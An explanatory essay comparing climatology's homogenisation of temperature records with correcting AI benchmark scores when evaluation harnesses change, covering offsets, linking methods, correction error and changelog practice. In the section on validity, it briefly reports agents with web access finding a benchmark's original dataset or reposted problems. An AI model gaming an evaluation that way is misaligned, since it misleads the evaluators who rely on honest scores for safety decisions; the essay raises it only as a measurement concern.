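# Correcting AI evaluation records when the measuring tools change: what climatology's homogenisation of station data can and cannot offer

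## What homogenisation is, and why evaluation scores may need it

Homogenisation removes changes caused by how people measured from a long record, so that what remains reflects the thing they were measuring. Climatologists developed it for temperature and rainfall series, which often run for a century or more and almost never come from a single instrument kept in one place. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also keep records over several years, and they often change the software they use as measuring instruments.

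When a weather station in the United States replaced its liquid-in-glass thermometer and wooden shelter with an electronic sensor in the mid-1980s, its recorded maximum temperatures fell by an estimated 0.4 °C on average and its minimum temperatures rose by about 0.3 °C. *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2* (Menne, Williams and Vose, 2009) gives these figures, which come from a 1991 study by Quayle and colleagues. Anyone who plots the maxima from such a station without knowing about the new sensor will see a cooling from one month to the next that was caused by the change of instrument.

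Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks given to AI models, can jump for the same kind of reason. The harness is the software that gives a model the test, runs it, reads its answers and scores them. LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap comes from the use of different harnesses. If a laboratory had tested LLaMA with the harness that gives the lower score, then switched to the other one and tested a new, equally good model, its chart would show a gain of about fifteen points.

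A break (climatologists also say "inhomogeneity") is a point in a record where a change of measurement shifts the values, and the offset is the size of that shift. Climate records and AI evaluation records both have breaks. Climatologists cannot measure past weather again, and many of their statistical methods make up for that. Evaluators can run an old AI model on the new harness and measure the offset directly, provided someone has kept the model file. They need statistical methods like those of climatology mainly when the old model is gone, when running it again costs too much, or when the old test no longer runs as it did.

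### Why station records break

A climate series is homogeneous if only weather and climate make it vary. *Homogeneity Adjustments of In Situ Atmospheric Climate Data* (Peterson, Easterling and colleagues, 1998) uses this definition, which dates back to a 1950 textbook. Few long series meet it, and *Exposure, instrumentation, and observing practice effects on land temperature measurements* (Trewin, 2010) lists new instruments and changes at the site itself among the most common reasons.

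The shelter around a thermometer can affect its readings as much as the thermometer itself. Before the Stevenson screen, a white louvred box, came into general use from the late nineteenth century on, observers fixed thermometers to shaded walls, to open stands or inside thatched sheds, which exposed them to different amounts of sunlight. Wallis, Osborn and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying exposure biases in early instrumental land surface air temperature observations*, collected 54 series of side-by-side readings from a Stevenson screen and an older arrangement. Annual means from the screen were up to 0.78 °C lower than those from older freestanding shelters, but mostly about the same as those from thermometers on walls. Stations in one region tended to adopt the screen at around the same time, often without recording the change. This break is unusually hard to find because the neighbouring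 stations that might have revealed it have the same break in their own records.

The hour of the reading also affects the record. Most observers in the U.S. network are volunteers who read a maximum and a minimum once a day and then reset the instrument. If they do this late on a hot afternoon, the next day's record starts near the hot day's peak, and the same heat can count twice. Similarly, readings at dawn can count a cold night twice. Before the 1940s most of these observers read near sunset. Since then they have moved steadily to mornings, which has by itself made the country's recorded warming too small. Menne and colleagues' correction for this change raises the trend by about 0.015 °C per decade in maxima and 0.022 °C per decade in minima.

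Stations also move, and their surroundings change. The series of minimum temperatures from Reno, Nevada, shows both effects. It has abrupt steps in the 1930s and 1990s from relocations, and from the 1970s it warms slowly relative to neighbouring stations, possibly because the city was growing around the station. When a record contains slow changes, removing only the jumps can make it worse. For example, if a tree grows beside a thermometer for thirty years and then comes down, the readings drift gradually and then return suddenly. If a climatologist removes the sudden return but not the drift, the corrected series has a trend that the place never had.

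Lundstad, Dobler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Homogenisation of Early Instrumental Temperature Data at the Global Scale*, add another cause, changes in how offices average and manage the readings. They ran three automated homogenisation programs over a database of 3,632 early temperature series from 125 countries. The three corrected versions differed less from one another than from the raw data. This suggests that whether the data are corrected matters more than which program is used, though all three programs compare stations with their neighbours and could make the same mistake.

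Menne and colleagues found about 6,000 breaks in maximum temperatures and 7,000 in minimum temperatures in roughly 120,000 station-years of U.S. data, or one for every 15 to 20 years of record. Only about half of them appear in the station histories. Between 1895 and 2007, the raw maxima rise by 0.018 °C per decade and the corrected maxima by 0.064 °C, so the artificial part is nearly as large as the climate trend. Warming is faster now. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) gives a worldwide human-induced rate of 0.27 °C per decade for 2016–2025. Even at that rate, an offset of 0.4 °C equals about fifteen years of warming.

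A single break can substantially change a station's trend. If a record of length *T* shifts by an offset *d* after a fraction *f* of its length, the slope of the best-fitting straight line changes by 6*f*(1 − *f*)*d*/*T*. For a station with maximum temperatures from 1895 to 2007 and a new sensor in 1986, *f* is about 0.8. A drop of 0.4 °C then lowers the station's trend by about 0.03 °C per decade, roughly half of the national figure.

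### What goes into an evaluation score

A benchmark score depends on many choices, and revising the harness can change any of them.

The task set is one part of the measuring tool that can change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, because of infrastructure trouble. Task sets can also change by accident. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite from Stanford. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected none of the official examples, because the data-preparation software had changed the order of its rows.

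The harness puts each question in a prompt with instructions for answering, and applies sampling settings, such as temperature, that control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Both vary even for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with a very simple multiple-choice format. Epoch AI found four different prompt templates in four public implementations, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When it varied the template and temperature on one of OpenAI's open models, scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a spread that large (the standard error of a single run near 77% is about three points), so some changes to a harness leave no detectable break in the scores.

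A model that works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, also needs a scaffold, the part of the setup that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone can shift scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the harness and describes the decisions it involves: what the model sees at each step, how its tool calls run, and when to retry, summarise or stop. The field uses "harness" loosely, so readers may need to check which meaning a source intends.

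Limits on time and computing are easy to overlook. The larger of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss 120B, needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and several companies that host it allow fewer. When a model reaches the limit before giving its answer, the failure looks like a lack of knowledge.

After the model responds, a parser must extract the answer from its text. For multiple-choice tests, the parser is usually a search pattern. Two of the four GPQA-Diamond prompts tell the model to finish with a line that reads "Answer:" and a letter, and the other two do not, so a pattern written for one prompt may miss correct answers to another. For free-text answers, a judge (another model or a classifier) does the grading. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a judge model, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can shift scores considerably.

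The analysis code comes last and turns graded outputs into a number. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. To compute it, some programs divide the model's total error by the number of tokens and others by the number of words. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 by one convention and 8.79 by the other on the same text with the same total error.

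The route by which the evaluator reaches the model, which lies partly outside the harness, can also cause breaks. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own programming interface and the standard one. Epoch AI found that one hosting service, reached through an intermediary, never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

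Published scores seldom come with these details. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports more than two dozen harnesses and calls gaps of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations "not uncommon". IBM is one of the institutions behind Every Eval Ever, a project described by Batzner and colleagues. It offers a common file format for evaluation results and a public database of them. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks (many of them variants of popular ones) and 31 harnesses and reporting formats. The platform that served the model is missing or unknown in 98% of entries. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature. The project keeps conflicting results side by side, including both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, and leaves users to decide how to handle them.

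### Comparable, correctable, valid

Arguments about AI evaluation scores often mix up three questions: whether two scores are comparable, whether a correction can make them comparable, and whether the test measures what it is meant to measure.

Two scores are comparable if the same model would have got the same result, chance aside, under both sets of conditions. The two perplexities of Llama-2-7B fail this. They are, however, correctable, and exactly so. If *L* is the total error, the two figures are

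P(token) = exp(*L*/N(tokens)) and P(word) = exp(*L*/N(words)),

and therefore

ln P(word) = [N(tokens)/N(words)] × ln P(token).

Anyone who knows the two counts can convert one figure into the other. The multiplier on the right is 1.28 for Llama-2-7B but 1.05 for OPT-6.7B, another model in the same comparison, because the two models split text into tokens differently. Even in this simple case, a single offset would not work for both models.

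No such formula exists for the two MMLU scores, so a correction would have to come from data. A link is a fitted rule that converts scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. Evaluators can estimate it from anchor models, which have scores on both versions, or with the help of anchor items, which are questions or tasks that stay unchanged in both. In a backfill, they run older models again on the new version. Climatologists use similar methods. In a parallel run, they measure the same thing with the old and new tools to compare them directly, as in Wallis and colleagues' 54 series. Without a parallel run, they use a reference series, a record usually built from nearby stations that shares the climate of the station under test but not its measurement changes. They need it because, as Peterson and colleagues point out, a real change in the climate can cause an apparent break in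 a station's record or mask a true one.

Homogenisation removes changes in a record's bias, but it does not establish that the record is valid. Menne and colleagues say that it does not bring observations up to an absolute standard. By convention, it adjusts older readings to match the current instrument, so if today's sensor reads 0.2 °C too low, the whole corrected series will too, though its trend will be right. A link between two versions of a benchmark has the same limit. Epoch AI describes agents with web access that found the original dataset, or sites that repost parts of a problem. If an agent can do that under both the old and new harnesses, its two scores may be comparable and still be a poor measure of its skill.

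### What a long record is for

Evaluators could avoid the problem by starting a new record at every change and never comparing scores across it, but they would lose the trend. If they keep a single uncorrected record, the formula for the weather station applies here too. Because *T* is in the denominator, the same jump distorts the trend more in a short record, and nearly all AI records are short. If a benchmark record spans three years and a harness revision halfway through adds five points, the revision alone adds 2.5 points a year to the fitted trend. In a forecast that extends the line for another two years, the error grows each year.

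Batzner and colleagues say that inconsistent reporting also harms studies of how quickly benchmarks saturate (reach the point where the best models get nearly everything right) and risk assessments under the European Union's AI Act, which have to be reproducible.

Safety decisions depend on old scores more directly. A developer may commit to a full round of dangerous-capability tests whenever a new model clearly outperforms the last one it tested in full. It may also defend a release by arguing that the new model does no better on some hazardous task than a predecessor already in public use. Both decisions compare a new score with an old one. If the harness has changed in between and now scores models too high, the developer runs some tests it did not need. Scores that are too low are more worrying, because if the new harness cuts long answers short, a more capable model could score no higher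 than its predecessor and never get the extra tests.

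## The theory: what a correction has to assume

When the harness has changed between two models, a developer who compares their scores has to split the difference into a part that comes from the models and a part that comes from the software. Climatologists split a station record in the same way, starting from a simple equation:

observed value = true value + offset of the tool + noise

The recorded value at time *t* is *y*(t) = *x*(t) + *d*(t) + *e*(t). For a weather station, *x* is the temperature under standard conditions, *d* is an offset that stays constant until someone changes the instrument, when it jumps, and *e* is random scatter around zero. *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) uses a fuller version in which each monthly value is the sum of a mean, a trend, a series of steps and noise.

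For a benchmark, *x* must be defined more carefully, because no harness is neutral. The "true value" can only mean the average score a model would get over many runs under declared reference conditions. If evaluators pick the old harness as the reference, its offset is zero by definition, and *d* is the amount the new harness adds to or subtracts from the score.

### Why one series is not enough

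Suppose a laboratory's model A scores 60% on the old harness. The laboratory then replaces the harness and finishes model B in the same week, and B scores 72%. An improvement in the model could account for all twelve points of the rise, or the new harness could, or B could be three points worse than A on a harness that adds fifteen points. For any number *c*, adding *c* to every true value after the change and subtracting *c* from the harness's offset leaves the observed series the same. A longer series does not help, since it still contains only the sum of the true values and the offset.

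The missing information has to come from outside the series. A document, such as a station history or a changelog, gives the date of the change. Knowing the date makes small breaks easier to find, because a test that searches every possible date needs a stricter threshold than a test of one known date, as Menne and Williams point out. But the date doesn't give the size of the break. To estimate this offset from the date alone, a climatologist has to assume that the climate did not jump at that moment, which is often reasonable. The same assumption is much less reasonable in AI evaluation, because the true value jumps with every new model.

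A parallel run does give the size of the offset. If the laboratory also runs model A on the new harness, *x* is the same in both of A's scores, so subtracting one from the other leaves the offset and some noise. If A scores 66% on the new harness, the harness accounts for six of the twelve points and the better model for the other six, provided the new harness raises B's score by as much as it raised A's.

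Where nobody made a parallel run, a neighbouring station can serve as the reference. Subtracting its series removes the shared climate and leaves the steps from both stations. It also removes much of the noise. If two series have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² once ρ exceeds one half. In the U.S. network, the correlation is at least 0.8 for 90% of the neighbouring series that Menne and Williams considered, so for those pairs the difference has at most 40% of the original variance. A step in the difference could still come from either station, so Menne and Williams compare each station with many others, at least seven at any time where possible, and attribute the step to the station that all the affected pairs have in common.

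### The possible forms of a link

Once evaluators have scores for the same models on both harnesses, they have to choose a rule for converting the remaining scores. The simplest rule is a constant shift, such as old = new − 6, and a single anchor model is enough to fit it.

A shift plus a slope also allows the two harnesses to spread models out differently. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the standard version from educational testing, which matches the mean and the standard deviation of the two sets of scores:

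old = mean(old) + [SD(old)/SD(new)] × (new − mean(new))

Fitting a straight line needs at least two anchor models, and in practice more. The alternative is to fit a curve, usually the equipercentile link, which matches each score on the new harness to the old-harness score with the same share of test-takers at or below it. If *F* and *G* are the cumulative distributions on the new and old harness, the link is old = *G*⁻¹(*F*(new)). Fitting it requires many anchor models as test-takers, and few benchmarks have that many.

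Ordinary regression, an obvious alternative to the linear link, gives the best single prediction of a missing score, but it pulls strong models' scores towards the average with each conversion, which is a drawback in a record of the strongest models. Suppose the anchor models average 66% on the new harness and 60% on the old, with a standard deviation of ten points on each and a correlation of 0.9. The linear link converts a new score of 86% to 80%, and 80% back to 86%. Regression multiplies the slope by the correlation, so it converts 86% to 78%, and the regression in the other direction converts 78% to about 82%.

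*The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real school examinations. The study split each exam into two overlapping halves, gave the methods only part of the data, and compared the results with the relationship in the full data. Many methods performed about equally well, so the choice among them mattered little, but leaving scores unadjusted did worse than 38 of the other methods in every one of 60 scenarios. Constant shifts and straight lines did worse near the ends of the score range, where the true relationship tends to bend. The study's smallest samples had 50 candidates per test, whereas evaluators who run the same models on both harnesses may have only three or four models. Those evaluators do avoid the study's hardest problem, which was that different groups had taken the two halves.

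### Scores that stop at 0% and 100%

The bend near the ends occurs because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A harness change that adds six points to a middling model's score can't add six to a score of 95%. Subtracting six points from every new score to recover the old one ignores these limits, and would turn a new score of 4% into an impossible old score of −2%.

One remedy is to apply the shift on a scale without limits. The logit of a score *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Model A's logit rises from 0.405 at 60% to 0.663 at 66%, a shift of 0.258, which multiplies its odds by 1.29. Dividing model B's odds of 2.57 by 1.29 and converting back gives a score of about 66.5% on the old scale, compared with 66% by subtraction. Like the odds-transform method that Benton and Carroll devised for exams, the logit shift leaves scores of 0% and 100% unchanged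 and preserves the models' ranking.

Half a point hardly matters, but the gap is much larger for a model that scores 95% on the new harness. Subtraction gives an old-harness score of 89%, and the logit shift gives about 93.6%. On a 500-question test, this model fails 25 questions on the new harness and would have failed 55 on the old one by subtraction, or about 32 by the logit shift.

Both could be wrong. Suppose the old harness had a faulty parser that missed one in eleven correct answers for every model. This would also lower A's score from 66% to 60%, but it would lower a score of 95% to 86.4%.

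| Score on new harness | Subtract 6 points | Logit shift | Lose 1 correct answer in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −2% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 66% (model A) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 72% (model B) | 66% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| 95% | 89% | 93.6% | 86.4% |

All three rules fit model A perfectly, so the evaluator cannot use A's total scores to choose between them, but could use a second anchor model that scores near 95%. Without one, the evaluator has to know what changed. A parser fault suggests the rule in the last column, while a change that makes most questions slightly easier suggests the logit shift. The corrected score depends more on this choice the further a model's score is from the anchor's, and in AI records the newest models are usually furthest away.

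### The error of the correction

The six-point shift is itself an estimate. Suppose the test has 500 questions and that, on the new harness, A passes 50 it used to fail (10%) and fails 20 it used to pass (4%). Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the shift. The mean is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and the standard error is

√[(0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06²)/500] = 0.0165,

or about 1.65 points. A 95% interval for the shift runs from roughly 2.8 to 9.2 points. If the evaluator had kept only the two totals and treated them as independent, the standard error would have come to 3.05 points. Keeping the result for each question nearly halves it, because the 430 questions with unchanged results cancel.

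Converting B's score with this shift adds the shift's error to B's own. At 72% on 500 questions, B's standard error is about 2.0 points. If the two errors are independent, the converted score has a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.65²), or 2.6 points.

Averaging over many models reduces only one of the two parts of the error. Suppose the evaluator converts twenty models' scores with the same shift and averages them. If the models' own errors are independent and about two points each, they shrink to about 0.45 points in the average. The error of the shift stays at 1.65 points because it affects every score in the same way. If the shift is two points too large, for example, all twenty converted scores are two points too low. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) raise the same concern about testing in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warning that an error in the conversion can affect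 every examinee's score.

This error cancels in comparisons among the twenty converted models, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. The full error remains in comparisons between them and the models on the old harness, which are the comparisons the correction is made for. In a three-year record with the change halfway through, the link alone gives the corrected trend a standard error of about 0.8 points a year. Errors also accumulate over successive revisions, so four links of this quality have a combined standard error of 3.3 points.

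Sometimes it is better not to correct. If the true offset is one point and the standard error of the estimate is 1.65, the correction will on average add more squared error than it removes. More questions or repeated runs would reduce the standard error, but they would not show whether the offset estimated from A applies to other models. The 1.65 does not include that uncertainty.

### When a link is valid

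Before fitting a correction, evaluators should check that the two scores measure the same thing. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for comparing agent scores directly: the same evaluation target, the same rule for what belongs to the candidate, and compatible conditions for everything else.

The rule about the candidate determines what counts as an offset. When evaluators compare models, the scaffold is part of the measuring tool, so they should remove the break that a better scaffold causes. When they compare complete agent systems, each developer supplies its own scaffold, so the same improvement is real progress. Removing it would be like removing real changes in the weather from a temperature record. A laboratory cannot determine what to correct until it has stated which of the two its record tracks.

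For benchmark revisions, Zhu and colleagues recommend running the same anchor candidates under both versions. If the shifts are roughly uniform and the rankings hold, maintainers may present the results as one linked series, labelled by version, with the evidence attached. Otherwise they should treat the versions as separate.

Testing specialists are stricter, and call a conversion "equating" only when it makes scores from two forms of a test interchangeable for any purpose. Moses lists six requirements: both forms must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability, and the conversion must be equitable, be the same for every group of test-takers, and work equally in both directions. He notes that these are aspirations that real tests seldom meet in full. A change of harness violates the second by definition, because "conditions" covers instructions, layout,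 timing and scoring, which a harness revision alters. A link between harnesses is therefore a weaker kind of conversion than equating, and may hold only for the group that supplied the data.

Equity means that, after conversion, a test-taker of any given ability has no reason to prefer one form to the other. This requires the forms to match in precision as well as on average. If a model's true score is two points below a safety limit, a harness with a standard error of one point will score it above the limit about 2% of the time, while a harness with a standard error of three points will do so about 25% of the time. A developer would care which harness was used, and correcting the scores with a shift, slope or curve would not change that. The evaluator would have to make the two harnesses equally precise, for example by repeating runs on the noisier one.

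Population invariance is probably the hardest requirement for AI evaluators to meet. The link between two tests must be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, explain that the link can differ between groups when the tests do not meet the standard for equating, and they offer measures of how large the differences are. AI models might be grouped by developer, model family or generation.

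There is evidence that the assumption of an equal shift for every model can fail badly. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 harness settings, which differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. If each change of settings moved every model's score by the same amount, all 12 would have the same gap between their best and worst scores. The gaps run from 18.5 points for Mixtral 8x7B to 58 points for Gemma 4 31B.

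Converting scores to logits does not make the shift constant here. In logits, Parupudi's figures give a range of about 0.8 for Mixtral, 1.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.9 for Gemma. This is a severe test, because the 26 settings differ more than most harness revisions do. Two of them compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer. Still, an evaluator who used Mixtral as the only anchor could badly misjudge the offset for Gemma.

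Other changes do less damage. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a paper on building benchmarks for agents, reports that switching to a grader from another model family shifted the scores but did not change how the models ranked. Pass thresholds still needed recalibrating.

### The objection about interval scales

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. One degree is the same difference in temperature at −10 °C as at 30 °C for physical reasons, but there is no comparable reason to treat a rise from 60% to 66% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 89% to 95%. Squaring the scores or taking their logits would keep the models in the same order but change the spacing between them. On this view, subtracting an offset makes sense for temperatures but has no clear meaning for ability.

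The dispute is much older than AI, and Moses traces it through a century of mental testing. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published their intelligence test in France in 1905, conceded that its scale was a ranking but used it as a measure for practical purposes. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales, which show only order, from interval scales, which have equal steps. Most test developers since then have judged a scale by its usefulness. Statistical models of test questions produce a scale with a definite unit, but the unit comes from the curve the modeller assumes.

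The objection that capability has no unit is sound, but it affects the correction less than one might expect. Asking what model B would have scored on the old harness means asking how many of 500 questions B would pass. Anyone who still has B and the old harness can check the answer, whether or not capability has a unit. A full-curve link also does not need equal score differences to represent equal differences in capability, because it pairs the same scores even if both sets are converted to logits or squared.

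Equal steps matter when the evaluator has too few anchor models to fit a curve and has to assume that the shift is constant on some scale. That assumption is about the harness, and the evaluator can test it with more anchor models. Climatologists have to make a similar assumption even though temperature has a proper unit. The new U.S. sensors lowered the recorded maxima but raised the recorded minima, so no single shift in degrees would have corrected both.

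The objection applies much more strongly to how people use a record after correcting it. Suppose one model generation moves from 60% to 66% and a later one from 89% to 95%, all on the same harness. Progress was steady in percentage points, but in logits the second gain is 3.3 times the first. Homogenisation cannot settle which description is right, so a claim that progress has sped up or slowed down needs its own argument for the scale. A decision that depends only on whether a new model beats its predecessor, or passes a fixed limit, does not need that argument, but it does need the link to be accurate near the score being compared against.

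## Documented changes: station histories and evaluation changelogs

A station history or a changelog gives the date of a break but not its size. A climatologist or an evaluator can often calculate the size if the document also describes the old and new procedures exactly and someone has kept more detailed data than the published figures. Climatologists have done this most thoroughly for changes in the hour at which American volunteers read their thermometers.

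### One hot day, counted twice

A maximum thermometer keeps the highest temperature since its last reset. Suppose that Monday's temperature peaks at 35 °C and has fallen to 33 °C by five in the afternoon, when the observer records the maximum and resets the thermometer. A cold front passes overnight, and Tuesday's temperature peaks at only 25 °C. At five on Tuesday, the thermometer shows a maximum of 33 °C, the temperature when it was reset on Monday. The two recorded maxima average 34 °C, although the two days' real maxima average 30 °C.

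An observer who resets the thermometer at seven in the morning correctly reads 35 °C on Tuesday and 25 °C on Wednesday. So if the station had changed from afternoon to morning readings, its maximums for the same weather would have averaged four degrees lower over those two days. One such pair of days lowers the average maximum for a 30-day month by 8/30, or about 0.27 °C.

Morning readings can instead count a cold night twice. If the temperature drops to 2 °C at six in the morning and is 3 °C when the thermometer is reset at seven, the next recorded minimum cannot be higher than 3 °C, even if the following night is no colder than 9 °C. A station that switches from afternoon to morning readings therefore stops double-counting hot days and starts double-counting cold nights, and both changes look like cooling in the record.

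Vose, Williams and colleagues (2003), in *An evaluation of the time of observation bias adjustment*, estimate that this carry-over can change a monthly mean by up to 2.0 °C. They also describe a less obvious effect. If the observer's day ends at seven in the morning, the April average includes the last 17 hours of 31 March and omits the last 17 hours of 30 April. The end of March is usually colder than the end of April, so the April average is usually too low. Errors of this kind can reach 1.5 °C in some months and places.

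The weather service changed the hour for the sake of rainfall measurements, not temperature. Volunteers recorded both, and around 1960 the service asked them to read in the morning, when less water would have evaporated from the gauge (Hausfather, *Understanding Time of Observation Bias*, 2015).

### From an hour in the station history to an offset

With hourly readings, anyone can work out what a volunteer would have written down at any reset hour, but the volunteers' stations don't have them. In 1986 Karl, Williams and Young published a model for estimating the error at such stations, which they developed using hourly data from 79 other stations for 1957–64. It predicts the error anywhere in the contiguous United States from the station's coordinates, the hour of the reading, and the usual temperature differences between day and night and between one day and the next. Both differences come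 from four neighbouring stations with hourly data. Large day-to-day differences matter because the error arises only when a hot or cold day is next to a day with a different temperature. A separate formula accounts for days assigned to the wrong month, using the hour of the reading and the temperatures of the current and previous months.

The station history supplies only one of these inputs, the hour. The offset comes from a known mechanism and detailed data recorded elsewhere, so the correction doesn't require a parallel run at the station.

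Vose and colleagues tested the model on hourly data from 500 stations for 1965–2001, years not used to develop it. They computed what each station would have reported at every possible reset hour, applied the correction, and compared the result with true midnight-to-midnight values. More than a third of the network's stations were read at seven or eight in the morning, and for those hours the correction reduced the average error from −0.15 °C to 0.003 °C in magnitude. Another third were read at five or six in the afternoon, and there it reduced the error from +0.51 °C to 0.04 °C. The model did badly around noon, leaving an error of about 0.2 °C, but only 4% of stations were read between ten and three.

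On these figures, a station that switches its observations from the usual afternoon hours to the usual morning ones records temperatures about 0.66 °C lower from the switch alone. Hausfather repeated the calculation with newer hourly data, from 2004–2014, and got about 0.6 °C.

A wrong hour in the station history would make the correction add an error instead of removing one. Vose and colleagues checked for this by inferring each station's hour from the pattern of its daily temperatures, a method that gets the schedule right in about 90% of cases. The national shares of morning and afternoon readers agreed closely with the documents. (This check would miss mistakes at individual stations that cancel out nationally.)

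In 2002 Balling and Idso suggested that the correction had put false warming into the U.S. record, which was rising faster than other data sets for the same country. Vose and colleagues found that the main comparison data set had shrunk in 1996 from at least 1,000 U.S. stations to no more than 150. For 1970–1995, before the loss, both data sets showed 0.25 °C of warming per decade. So did a group of 248 stations outside the network that had always used a midnight reading and needed no correction. Their result is hard to explain if the correction is creating the warming. Hausfather adds that programs that compare stations with their neighbours, and ignore the documented hours, produce nearly the same national record.

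### Raw and corrected data side by side

Anyone who doubts the correction can look at the data without it. The U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) keeps the national station data, and NOAA's *U.S. Historical Climatology Network (USHCN)* offers them in three versions: raw, corrected for observing time only, and fully corrected. The national trends for 1895–2007 that Menne and colleagues calculated from the three versions, in °C per decade, are:

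| | Raw | Corrected for observing time | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum temperature | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| Minimum temperature | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.075 |

With all three columns, a reader can see how much each correction contributes. The correction for observing time accounts for about a third of the total adjustment to maxima and nearly all of the net adjustment to minima. By Hausfather's 2015 figures, it adds just under 0.3 °C overall to a century's warming of about 0.9 °C. The United States is unusual, because worldwide the corrections are relatively small and, once the oceans are included, reduce the estimated warming of the past century.

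NOAA also publishes the correction program, with a test data set and the output it should produce. It usually reruns the program over the whole record every day, so the corrected value for a month in 1930 can change from one day to the next. Users therefore have to cite a version number and a date. The global collection of more than 25,000 stations comes in unadjusted and adjusted files too. In NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network* (2019), the adjusted files have a flag wherever the program deleted a value because the station had too many breaks.

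A correction procedure can break, so it needs its own changelog. In February 2013 NOAA logged that its U.S. data had been missing the seasonal part of the observing-time correction since 22 October 2012. The program that compares neighbouring stations had still supplied an annual average correction. Someone who downloaded only the adjusted file, undated, in January could not have known that the seasonal part was missing.

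The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that coordinates climate measurements, has turned habits like these into rules. Its *About Essential Climate Variables* lists the ten current monitoring principles, which date from 2024 and replace a set that the parties to the UN climate convention adopted in 2003. Under these principles, operators should assess the effect of a new system before introducing it, and should run old and new instruments together long enough to determine the difference between them. They should record the history of sites, instruments, procedures and processing algorithms, treat these records "with the same care as the data themselves", and give users open access to the raw data. The World Meteorological Organization's *Managing changes* also calls a parallel run of old and new instruments the best practice.

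The principles are not binding. They use "should" throughout, and in 2024 the convention's scientific body only "encouraged" governments to consider them. Much of the statistical work in climatology exists because earlier operators did not follow such rules.

### A number and a letter

AI evaluators have begun to keep records like station histories. Since February 2026, Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, has given each task a two-part version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could give the same model a different result, such as a bug fix that affects scores, new scoring logic, a different data set or a reworded prompt. The letter advances when a change affects how people call the task, such as renaming a setting. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out this policy and requires a changelog entry for each new version.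 After a change from 3-A to 3-B, a user may have to edit a script but can keep the old scores. After a change to 4-A, the old scores may no longer be comparable.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows how comparing scores across versions can go wrong, using illustrative scores from MLE-bench, a test in which agents enter machine-learning competitions. GPT-4o produces a valid entry in 90.9% of competitions under version 3. A user then upgrades to version 4 and tests GPT-5, which scores 95.5%. According to the changelog, version 4-B raised the time limit for each competition to six minutes and made processor and memory limits adjustable. GPT-5 may have done better just because it had more time.

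The guide offers two remedies. In a backfill, the user runs GPT-4o again under version 4, where it gets 92.0% in the example. The version change then accounts for 1.1 of the 4.6 points and the model for 3.5. The user can instead freeze the old version by installing the earlier software and running GPT-5 on it. GPT-5 gets 94.0% there, so the version change accounts for 1.5 points and the model for 3.1. The two splits can differ because a longer time limit can help one model more than the other.

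Comparable scores can still be too imprecise to tell two models apart. In this invented example, the scores have standard errors of between 4.4 and 7 points, so the difference between the models has a standard error of about 7 points after the backfill and 9 after the freeze, which is too large to distinguish either gap from zero.

A companion guide, Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, overinterprets a similar difference. GPT-4o submits the same share of valid entries under both versions, but the share that beat the median human competitor rises from 45.5% to 59.1%, which the guide attributes to the longer time limit. If the runs are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance would explain it just as well. The example does illustrate that an offset applies to one metric and not to a whole benchmark, since more time may improve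 the quality of an agent's entries without making them more likely to be valid.

### Reuse, regrade or rerun

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, has a finer rule. Its maintainers give each task a three-part version number. If a change is harmless, such as an edit to the documentation, they reuse the old results. If the verifier (the program that checks the agent's work) changes, they regrade by running the new verifier on the files that agents left in earlier runs. They rerun the agents only if the task itself changes, through new instructions, tools, data or resource limits. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends trying these options in that order for each task, so that revising ten tasks does not require rerunning all the others.

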